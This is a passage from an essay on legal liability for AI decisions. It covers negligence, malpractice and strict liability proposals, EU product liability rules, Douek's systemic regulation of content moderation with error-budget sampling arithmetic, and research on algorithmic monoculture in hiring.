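In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose rules that would make such claims easier. They see an AI program as something like an agent that acts for people and creates risks but has no intentions. Where necessary, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead owe a duty of reasonable care. Stricter human standards would still apply, so a company whose AI manages clients' money as a fiduciary would owe those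 clients the highest standard of care.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats had some understanding that his words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to today's AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so the law has no reason to require a guilty mind in their case.

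They apply this to a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They argue that a court should compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't investigate anything before it answers. Its designers should choose training data carefully, test for false accusations, filter them out and update the system as new problems appear. A user who publishes the accusation must take reasonable steps to check it.

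Holding companies liable for negligence when their chatbots defame people deliberately departs from neutrality between human and AI speech. A newspaper columnist who defames a senator is liable only if she knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A company whose chatbot made the same claim would be liable for carelessness. Even if the threat of lawsuits doesn't deter the chatbot itself, it could lead the company to make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about public figures. Ayres and Balkin answer a related worry, about readers' interest in the speech, by pointing out that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because people want to listen, but this doesn't show how much useful speech a negligence rule would prevent.

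For the house buyer, a lot depends on how specific the vendor's foresight must be. Anyone could foresee that some valuations would be wrong. If that is enough, the presumption covers every error the model makes and comes close to strict liability. If the vendor had to foresee a problem with basements in this particular county, the presumption would rarely help anyone.

Bathaee would vary the test with how closely people supervise a model and how well they can understand it. Ordinary intent tests would still apply to an appraiser who supervised a transparent model. If the model were opaque, relying on it blindly could itself be evidence of guilty knowledge, for instance if she saw absurd prices and carried on. A negligence test would apply if a transparent model worked alone. If an opaque model worked alone, whoever built or used it would bear the risk of errors they could not foresee, at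 least where mistakes could do serious damage.

Bathaee would also shift the burden of proof in cases that depend on the reasons for a decision. A company relying on an opaque, unsupervised model would have to prove that the decision was justified. This would encourage companies to have people check decisions, as he intends, but it would also encourage them to hire people who merely click "approve".

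*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) asks whether the law should treat the people who build models like doctors. A jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole industry has been careless, but in a malpractice case it can decide only whether the professional departed from customary practice. Expert witnesses usually have to establish what the custom is, and it can include methods that only a minority of the profession accepts. In many states, courts won't hear a claim unless another member of the profession has certified that it has merit. But a professional can't use a contract to escape liability for malpractice.

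Choi thinks the malpractice standard suits work that is essential to society, depends on judgment because the science is unsettled, and sometimes ends badly even when done competently. Building AI models only partly fits that description. Modelers choose many settings because they worked before, without knowing why, but preparing data is mostly routine. The basement error looks like a mistake in routine work, so ordinary negligence would suit it better than malpractice.

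For now, Choi favours strict liability, because people do not yet depend on AI as they depend on medicine. He compares AI to aviation in 1938, when an influential summary of American tort law classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because it was not yet common or essential. As AI becomes essential, he would switch to a malpractice standard where experts disagree and a negligence standard where they agree. AI has spread widely since he wrote, so by his test the case for strict liability is already weaker.

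The malpractice standard is particularly weak at handling shared errors. Choi notes that modelers commonly reuse data that others have compiled. If every vendor buys the same county records and none checks the basements, then not checking is the custom, so the 3,000 buyers would lose.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) develops a proposal to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the house buyer, since the vendor could not defend itself by showing that it took care. But every large dataset contains some errors, so courts would have to decide how many a vendor may leave in, which seems much like asking what was reasonable.

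Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to use AI from people who have no say in it, such as a patient who doesn't know that the hospital uses it. The appraisal firm chose the model and could have asked the vendor for the model's error rates. The buyer may have known only that she was paying for a valuation. A rule that required both to protect themselves would be much harder on the buyer.

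Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts infer culpability from how a system was built and run, an approach they call operational agency. In the basement case, a court could look at what the vendor trained the model to do, what its tests showed and which checks it skipped. If the tests had flagged the basements and a manager released the model anyway, those records would support a finding close to recklessness, and the court would not have to pretend that the model had a mind. If no test had covered basements, the records might show carelessness or nothing at all. Either way, the buyer needs documents that only the vendor has.

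The table shows what each approach would require of the buyer.

| Approach | What the buyer must prove | How the approach helps her |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud law as it stands | The firm did not believe the valuation, and she relied on it | It doesn't |
| Ayres and Balkin | The vendor or firm did not take reasonable care | If the claim requires intent, the court presumes that the program intended foreseeable results |
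| Bathaee, for an opaque model working alone | The valuation was wrong and caused her loss | If the case turns on reasons, the company must justify the valuation |
| Choi's malpractice standard | The modeler departed from customary practice, usually through an expert | The modeler can't rely on a contractual waiver |
| Herbosch on training data | The data were inadequate and caused her loss | She needn't prove carelessness |
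| Operational agency | Someone was culpable | Records of how people built and ran the system count as evidence |
| Strict liability for every error | The valuation was wrong and caused her loss | She needn't prove carelessness or a defect |

### Strict liability and safer machines

Strict liability is the simplest of these rules and requires the least of the buyer. It also gives the vendor a reason to look for errors that nobody would blame it for missing. Its best-known drawback, raised by Abbott, is that it may keep safer machines out of use.

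Suppose human appraisers overvalue 4% of houses by $40,000 each, which costs buyers an average of $1,600 per valuation. Buyers can prove carelessness in a quarter of these cases, so the firm pays an average of $400 per valuation. A model that overvalues 2% of houses by the same amount reduces the buyers' average loss to $800. But if the firm is strictly liable for the model, it pays all of that $800. Switching to the model halves the harm but doubles the firm's liability, so the firm will keep its human appraisers unless the model saves more than $400 per valuation in other costs.

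The firm hesitates only because the law treats human errors and the model's errors differently. If it were strictly liable for its human appraisers' errors too, the appraisers would cost it $1,600 per valuation and the model $800, so it would switch to the model. Abbott would remove the difference by relaxing the rule for machines. Tightening the rule for people would also remove it, but that would be a drastic change, since appraisers would have to pay for every honest mistake and would charge more to cover the cost.

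Bathaee objects that strict liability makes sense only if a company can predict harm well enough to prevent it or insure against it. This is only partly right, because the vendor can test the model on different types of house, release it in a few counties first or set money aside for mistakes in general without foreseeing the basement error.

Insurance is the harder part, because an insurer may see few claims against the model for years and then face one for $120 million. If the vendor has no insurance and is worth $20 million, the buyers will recover at most a sixth of their losses.

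Bathaee also expects strict liability to favour large companies, which can survive a huge claim more easily than newcomers can. That could make shared errors worse, because if only two vendors can bear the risk, more appraisers will use the same model and the same mistake will harm more buyers.

Herbosch raises a related concern about systems that largely benefit people other than those who build or use them. If a vendor pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit, it has too little reason to sell a model that would leave society better off.

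Ordinary product liability is less strict than the rule in this example, because the buyer must also prove a defect. Selbst points out that this requirement is awkward when no model is perfect. Suppose a sound model would overvalue 1% of houses and this one overvalues 2%. Half of the errors would have happened anyway, and a buyer may be unable to show that hers was not one of them. The basement buyers' case can be easier to prove because they can all point to the same flaw, though a shared flaw also does more damage at once.

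### When the loss is a missed job or loan

A buyer who overpaid by $40,000 has an obvious loss. Suppose the model instead undervalues a house by $40,000, so a bank refuses a woman a mortgage. Her loss is less obvious, because she has not overpaid or lost anything she owned. Another bank might lend to her a week later, or she might never get the house. If she had got the loan, she might have prospered or defaulted.

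Strict liability is even harder to apply to hiring. If ten people apply for one job, nine will be rejected even if the employer chooses perfectly, and an employer who was strictly liable for every rejection would have to compensate all nine. Even if the law does not require a guilty mind, it still has to define which rejections are wrongful, such as those where the employer ignored a relevant qualification or used a test that excluded women without good reason.

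Tort law is little help with that definition. Selbst places employment and lending among the uses of AI that tort law does not regulate, and notes that some US states bar tort claims for purely economic loss, on the theory that contracts should deal with it. A court that adopted one of the standards above would therefore do little for a rejected applicant unless a legislature also gave her a claim. Disparate-impact law already gives some applicants a claim that does not require intent.

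### The European Union's rules

The European Union has extended strict liability to software, but mostly for other kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

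The directive also eases the burden of proof. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The rules mainly concern manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a bank or employer that only uses a model is not normally liable under them.

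Liability under Article 6 of the directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover discrimination or pure economic loss, and the directive's introductory recitals list both, along with privacy infringements, as harms that do not trigger liability by themselves.

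The directive lets a homebuyer claim compensation if faulty software in a boiler burns down her house, but not if faulty software makes her overpay for the house by $40,000. It also doesn't help the woman whose mortgage the bank refused, or an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejected. An applicant who became clinically depressed might try to claim, but she would have to show that the hiring software was not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

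A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national fault rules, including for discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to show fault and that the output harmed them.

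In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. A rejected applicant can still sue under equality law or national liability law. But if she sues for negligence, she must prove fault and causation without the help the proposal would have given her.

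## The case for regulating the whole system instead of each decision

The approaches so far depend on a wronged person finding out and bringing a case. Some lawyers would instead have regulators examine all of a system's decisions together and impose duties that apply before any harm occurs. They compare a company that makes millions of automated decisions to a tax office, which the law controls partly through rules about how it organises and checks its work.

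*Governing Online Speech* (Douek 2021) applies this idea to content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform removes, labels or shows to fewer people. Douek, now a law professor at Stanford, developed the idea further in a 2022 article.

### Choosing which errors to make

In March 2020 Facebook banned ads for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its software then hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while some scammers' mask ads kept running. Blocking the volunteers was a wrongful action, or false positive, and letting the scammers through was a missed action, or false negative. A stricter filter would have caught more scammers but also blocked more volunteers.

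Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, excluding spam and fake accounts, or about 1.1 million a day. Even if it had been right 99% of the time, it would have made about 11,000 mistakes a day. Douek concludes that error is certain at this scale. The law should therefore be based on what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error are preferable.

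When engineers set up moderation software, they already make a single decision about speech that applies to everybody. A typical model scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform removes every post above a certain score. Lowering that cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7 removes more hate speech but also more innocent jokes.

American free-speech law allows a good deal of harmful speech to avoid silencing anyone who has a right to speak. Douek thinks platforms can no longer work this way, partly because abuse can drive other people into silence. She wants them to weigh the speaker's interest against other people's, and to have stronger reasons for harsher measures. Procedural safeguards should also depend on the stakes. Adding a link to every post about 5G needs fewer safeguards than deleting someone's account.

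To readers who think this gives up on rights, she replies that "No legal system guarantees a right to an accurate decision." Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to protect the innocent, and so they acquit some guilty people. Breaking up the big platforms would not avoid the problem, since people would write just as many posts. She asks platforms to say openly which errors they have chosen to risk, and why.

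### Accountability theater

Lawmakers have mostly tried to make platforms accountable by giving users rights, such as the right to know why a platform removed their post and to appeal the decision. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that this produces "accountability theater", a show of accountability that changes little.

A platform that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would get a distorted picture of them, because people care more about their own posts than about other people's. Douek told Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's removed. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up.

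Winning an appeal restores one post without changing the filter that removed it. Appeals take time and money, and Douek knew of no evidence that giving every user more process makes decisions more accurate. Reviewers can also miss the reason for a decision. If a platform removes a harmless-looking post because a hundred accounts are working together to harass someone, a reviewer who sees only that post can't tell whether the platform was right.

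Douek therefore focuses on decisions that the company makes before anyone posts, such as how strict to make the filter, which fact-checkers to hire and how fast to let posts spread. Twitter, for example, began asking users whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, a change that no appeal about a single post would have led to. Twitter reported that 40% more people then opened the article first.

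Cory Doctorow's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022) summarizes the proposals in a draft of the article. Staff who enforce the rules would work separately from those who lobby politicians or try to increase the number of users. Each year, the platform would publish a plan explaining the purpose of its rules, how it will enforce them and what could go wrong. It would also disclose how its errors are distributed. Reviewers would examine "aggregated claims", meaning all removals under a particular rule over a particular period, to find mistakes with a common cause.

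### An error budget

A numerical limit on errors follows naturally from Douek's questions, though she does not propose one. Under such an error budget, a company would declare in advance how often its system may be wrong, with one limit for wrongful actions and another for failures to act. Reviewers would measure both rates by checking random samples of decisions. If a sample showed that the system had crossed a limit, the company would have to find the cause, report it and correct it. Nobody would need to prove that an employee was careless or had a guilty mind.

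The two limits must be separate because a single error rate can make a useless system look accurate. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, software that removes nothing is right 99.9% of the time. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. It caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and it left most of them alone.

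They recommend reporting two other numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of removals that are correct, so limiting wrongful removals means setting a minimum for precision. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removes, so limiting missed posts means setting a minimum for recall. A budget might also need to cover mistakes that neither number measures. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide for people who work in the field, separately counts cases where the moderator was right to act but chose the wrong action, such as deleting an account when a warning would have been enough.

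Precision takes fairly little work to measure, because reviewers only have to check a random sample of removed posts. To measure recall, they have to look for violations among the posts still up, which may contain very few. If one visible post in a thousand breaks the rules, reviewers must check about 96,000 posts to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value.

Wei and colleagues reduce the reviewing work by having a second model sort posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. Reviewers then sample from every group but check more posts in the groups where the answer is least certain. In simulations, the best version saved up to half the work. Bias in the second model doesn't bias the result, because people still judge every sampled post and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

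### What a 0.5% ceiling permits

Suppose a platform's software removes 10 million posts a day, and at most 0.5% of those removals may be wrongful. That limit permits 50,000 wrongful removals a day, or about 18 million a year. At 0.6%, the platform would wrongly remove 60,000 posts a day, so an auditor who can't tell the two rates apart could overlook 10,000 extra mistakes a day.

A sample of 1,000 removals is far too small. The auditor would expect five mistakes at the lower rate and six at the higher one, and luck alone could easily change the count by two or three. The sample she needs is roughly

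*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the limit, 0.005, and *p*₁ is the rate she wants to detect, 0.006. The number 1.645 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the platform is exactly at its limit. The number 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of catching a platform that is running at 0.6%. The answer is about 33,000 removals. She would expect about 165 mistakes at the limit and 198 at the higher rate, and she would order an investigation if she found more than 186.

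At a minute per post, 70 people could check the sample in a day. Three people could do it in a month, but by then a platform with a 0.6% error rate would have wrongly removed 300,000 more posts than its error budget allowed.

The sample would not have to grow if the platform made 100 million decisions a day. But nobody could hold one of the bank's loan officers to such a limit, because with 500 decisions a year she would average two or three mistakes at either rate, and nobody could tell from her record which rate was hers. Regulators can set a more exact standard for a large system than for a person, whether the system consists of software or of thousands of employees.

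They would have to keep checking, though, because a single software update can change the rate overnight.

An overall rate can also hide a group that fares much worse. Suppose one removal in a thousand is of a Welsh post, and a fifth of those removals are wrongful because the software mistakes some common Welsh words for insults.

| Removed posts | Removals a day | Wrongful removals a day | Expected in the sample |
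|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 33 posts, 7 mistakes |
| All others | 9,990,000 | about 47,950 (0.48%) | 32,967 posts, 158 mistakes |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 49,950 (just under 0.5%) | 33,000 posts, 165 mistakes |

The platform stays within its budget even though Welsh speakers face an error rate about 40 times everyone else's. The auditor would notice seven mistakes in 33 posts if she sorted her results by language, but would see nothing wrong if she looked only at the total. A group with only 100 removals a day would probably not appear in her sample.

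She could fix this for Welsh by drawing a separate sample of Welsh removals. Checking 500 would put the error rate at 20%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. But she has to know which groups to check, and she can't draw a separate sample for every dialect, hobby and profession. Complaints from Welsh speakers may alert her to a problem she would not have looked for.

### The Digital Services Act

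The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, combines duties covering a platform's whole moderation system with rights for individual users. Most platforms must publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, the number of complaints, and how often the platform reversed a decision.

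Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. They must report every six months, and each year they must assess how their services could harm, for example, free expression, elections or children. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and they must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

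When a platform removes a user's post, it must give her its reasons and at least six months to complain free of charge. It can't leave the complaint to software alone. If she is still unhappy, she can go to court or to an approved dispute-settlement body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

The two parts can support each other. If a Welsh speaker complains, the platform may restore her post. If hundreds do, their complaints appear in its report, and an auditor can ask why it didn't treat the Welsh errors as a risk to free expression. Douek welcomed the risk assessments when she spoke to Hendrix in 2022, while the act was still a draft. But she saw little value in keeping appeals open for six months, since most people would have lost interest in the post by then.

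The act contains most of an error budget. It requires platforms to publish an error rate, but it doesn't limit how high the rate may be or define accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that a draft reporting template included an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" without specifying how to calculate them, which would let each platform choose the measure that made it look best.

### What the wrongly treated person gets

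Suppose a baker relies on her page for orders, and the platform deletes it by mistake. Her loss is no smaller because the platform made only 49,000 other mistakes that day. Negligence law also leaves some people uncompensated when a reasonable risk turns out badly, but it lets her ask a court whether the risk was reasonable. She could not do that if staying within the budget were a complete defence.

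A legislature could avoid this by limiting what the budget excuses. A platform that stayed within its limits would not be fined for its error rate, but the baker could still complain and bring any claim the law already gave her. An employer also could not excuse discrimination, such as a deliberate refusal to hire women, by showing that its other decisions were very accurate.

*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick's 2023 response in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, defends individual rights more broadly. Klonick, a law professor at St. John's, agrees that platforms are complex systems and that appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she objects to making people choose between regulating the system and protecting individual rights. Individual decisions are part of the system, and human reviewers' decisions about reported posts help improve the automatic filters. She fears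 that Douek's argument could undo protections that users' advocates fought hard to win.

She also accuses Douek of attacking a view that scholars don't hold. In her own 2018 article, one of Douek's main targets, she described how automatic filters and human reviewers worked together and urged readers to stop relying on analogies with free-speech law. She points out that the Digital Services Act's duties depend on a platform's type and size and that several of them concern automated moderation.

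Douek's best reply on remedies is the aggregated claim. If reviewers examined all the Welsh removals together, the platform could restore every wrongly removed post, including those by people who never complained. Ordinary appeals would help only the people who knew about them and had time to file one. Douek also accepts that individual mistakes can be an early warning of a wider failure.

In a later paper, *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, Douek comes closer to Klonick's view. She credits the board with meaningful reforms of Meta's moderation systems, although it decides individual cases. The Welsh example also favours keeping complaints, because they can reveal errors that a random sample misses. But it doesn't show that every complaint needs a small trial. A platform could answer most complaints quickly and spend more on finding out what they have in common.

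### Who checks the errors and who defines them

Under the Digital Services Act, the platform pays its own auditor, who may judge it leniently to keep the contract. To limit this, the act bars auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result, selling the platform related services around the time of the audit, or auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A regulator could go further by choosing the random sample itself and secretly including posts that its own staff had already judged. It could then detect an auditor who passed too many known mistakes.

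Klonick doubts that more reporting will end accountability theater. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, which found that closer observation could lead workers to hide what they were doing. Annual plans and audits could become theater as easily as appeals could. Random samples are harder to stage than a written plan, but only if the platform can't influence which posts the auditor sees.

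A platform can also make its error rate look better by choosing what to count. Suppose 9 million of its 10 million daily removals are spam, with 9,000 mistakes, and the other million are posts it considers hateful or false, with 41,000 mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.5%, within the budget, but the rate for the second group is 4.1%. Facebook's total for the last quarter of 2020 rises from 105 million actions to more than 2.4 billion if it includes spam and fake accounts.

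A platform can also lower its count of missed posts by loosening its rules, because reviewers usually judge posts by those rules. If it stops banning a particular insult, for example, reviewers no longer count posts containing that insult as missed. This could easily happen, since platforms have been loosening their hate speech rules in line with the Trump administration's demands, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. To keep the figures comparable, a regulator could require separate rates for each type of content and have reviewers apply both the old and new rules for a while after each change.

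But a government that defines errors in speech gains power over speech. Klonick considers this the most dangerous part of Douek's plan because an agency would police the "quality" of moderation without a settled definition of quality, at the stage the public can least easily see. Pluralistic quotes Douek's answer: "The only thing worse than trying to define 'quality' is not trying." She would also have regulators check how well a platform enforces its own rules, rather than decide which speech is harmful.

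The error budget still faces a constitutional problem in the United States. Douek told Hendrix that the government could not order a platform to keep its error rate within a certain range, or to prefer one kind of error to the other. For speech, an American regulator would probably have to let the platform choose its own limits and check only whether it reported honestly. The platform could then set very high error limits, though it would have to defend them in public.

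Free-speech law would not block a limit on wrongful loan refusals, but wrongful refusals are hard to measure. A reviewer can reread a deleted post but can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants its model had turned down, and accept that some would default.

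## Hiring: whether shared errors wrong the people they exclude

If a manager throws away every application that mentions golf, the best-qualified golfer generally has no legal claim against him unless golf is a proxy for something like age or sex, though she can still apply elsewhere.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that rejecting applicants for arbitrary reasons is acceptable for one employer but not across a whole market. In their view, an employer has no general duty to applicants to choose well, since choosing badly mostly defeats its own aims. But suppose most employers use the same screening program, and it has learned to reject golfers because of a quirk in its data. Golfers then lose access to work. A harm that serious needs a justification, and there is none if the rule doesn't help employers find better staff. Even a rule that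 does help may not be justified if the exclusion is severe enough. Their objection would apply even to a program that treats every race and both sexes equally.

Creel and Hellman would even make it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). But they doubt that breaking up a monopoly would be enough, because rival vendors' models can make the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data. They put more weight on randomness. Several models are often about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, so an employer could pick one of them at random for each application and lose very little accuracy.

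Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every employer rejects by the share expected if the rejections were unrelated. If three employers each reject half their applicants, chance alone would have all three reject one person in eight. If all three actually reject the same one in four, the measure is 2. In their experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than would happen by chance. Models built on the same general-purpose AI system gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers had adapted it.

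### Four million applications to one vendor

Creel and Hellman's worry is realistic, since by May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used screening algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records obtained from another vendor, pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

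Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. A typical position drew about 2,400 applications, so the researchers assume that an employer would rarely look at anyone the model had not recommended.

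They tested the recommendations with the four-fifths rule. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact, provided the gap is too large to be chance. The rule comes from the federal guidelines that the Justice Department declared unconstitutional in June 2026, but pymetrics had accepted it as the relevant standard.

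Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90, a comfortable pass. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported a similar result.

The guidelines, however, apply the test to each job. Pooling jobs can hide large disparities within them. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women might be identical. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions one at a time, 82 of the 772 with enough data on Black applicants (10.6%) showed disparate impact against them, as did 47 of 883 for Asian applicants. These counts are corrected for the false alarms expected from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the count for Black applicants is 136.

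About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of those 82 positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games contained nothing obviously connected with race.

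New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but the worked example in its guidance appears to merge data from several employers, and pymetrics passed a test calculated the same way. A court that considers an employer's bias tests, as Connecticut's new act allows, should therefore ask whether any of them covered the job in question.

An employer that fails the four-fifths rule can still raise the business-necessity defence, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well.

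### Rejected every time

In the records, 84% of people applied to only one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people, but systemic rejection was more common than would be expected by chance whatever the number of applications.

As a rough baseline, if every position had independently turned away 42% of its applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, and about one in 6,000 who applied to ten would have been rejected from all ten. The researchers' comparison is more careful because it uses each position's actual rejection rate.

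Results repeated partly because Pymetrics kept applicants' gameplay for 330 days and reused it for any other position they applied to in that period. In 42 cases it used one model at more than one company, so anyone who applied to more than one of them automatically got the same score. But few applicants were scored by the same model at different companies. Most of the repetition came from different models that scored the same gameplay similarly.

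To find out whether applying more widely would protect people from systemic rejection, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also limited people to jobs that similar applicants had sought. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

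For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the largest earlier experiment on first-round hiring, in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Among invented applicants with ten applications each, 6.4% would be expected to hear back from nobody if the firms' decisions were independent, and the actual figure was 3.2%. Across the whole experiment, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

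That comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants vary, and someone who suits few jobs will often be rejected even by employers that decide independently. Suppose employers reject 75% of the weaker half of applicants for each position and 9% of the stronger half, or 42% overall. Even if every decision is independent, 2.8% of people who apply to ten positions will be rejected from all of them. That is more than 150 times the rate from the rough calculation above, and not far below the 4% in the pymetrics records.

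The records therefore show that rejections coincide, but not how many were mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. They also saw recommendations rather than final hiring decisions, and screening by games may work differently from screening by CV. These doubts affect the finding on race less, because a worker can begin a disparate-impact case without proving that she was a better candidate than the person who got the job.

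### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Measuring shared mistakes requires knowing the right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers 71 language models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with known right answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched only a third of the time. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even if they came from different companies.

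The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with a person's. When one model rated a CV higher than the person did, the others tended to as well, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This figure probably overstates how far the models share errors, because if the person underrated a good CV, every model that rated it correctly would count as making the same mistake.

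In a simulation with 20 firms, each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had selected applicants independently. But all the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

If these results carry over to real hiring, a ban on dominant vendors would achieve less than its supporters hope, because ten employers could buy from ten different vendors and still reject many of the same people. Adding randomness also has limits, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out mathematically. Retraining a model with fresh randomness can help an applicant if the original model rejected her because of bad luck in training, but not if the data contain nobody like her.

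Suppose one in 1,000 good employees learned the trade in the army. A random sample of 1,000 good employees has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on that sample may reject army-trained applicants, however many times the vendor retrains it. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of including none falls to 0.7%. The remedy for these applicants is more data, but a vendor has little reason to pay for it when the model's overall accuracy already looks good.

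### Whether a shared model leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics are wrong to count who passes the first screen. They look instead at who ends up with a job, and they point out that a shared model doesn't change the number of jobs.

In their example, three candidates, here called Ana, Bea and Carl, compete for one job at each of two firms. Firm 1 hires first, and all rankings of the candidates are equally likely.

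If the firms share a ranking, they hire the top two applicants. Carl gets no job when he ranks last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible combinations of rankings. Carl misses out if Firm 1 ranks someone else first, as it does in four of its six possible rankings, and Firm 2 ranks the other remaining candidate above him, as it does in three of its six. That makes 12 combinations out of 36. His risk is one in three whether the firms use separate rankings or share one, because three equally placed people are competing for two jobs.

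The earlier example of ten employers gave a different result because it fixed each employer's rejection rate and ignored the number of vacancies. If more people get offers when employers decide independently, there must be more jobs, or some people must turn their offers down. When firms share a ranking, an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. For example, if Ana takes the first job, Bea moves to the top of the list for the second.

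Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that a shared model is worse because it leaves out the same people year after year. They reply that separate models can do this too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates Ana, Bea, Carl and Firm 2 ranks them Carl, Bea, Ana. The firms hire Ana and Carl. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire Ana and Carl again, and Bea is left out both times. If the firms shared a ranking, whoever came last would miss out, so a change in who came last would always change who was excluded.

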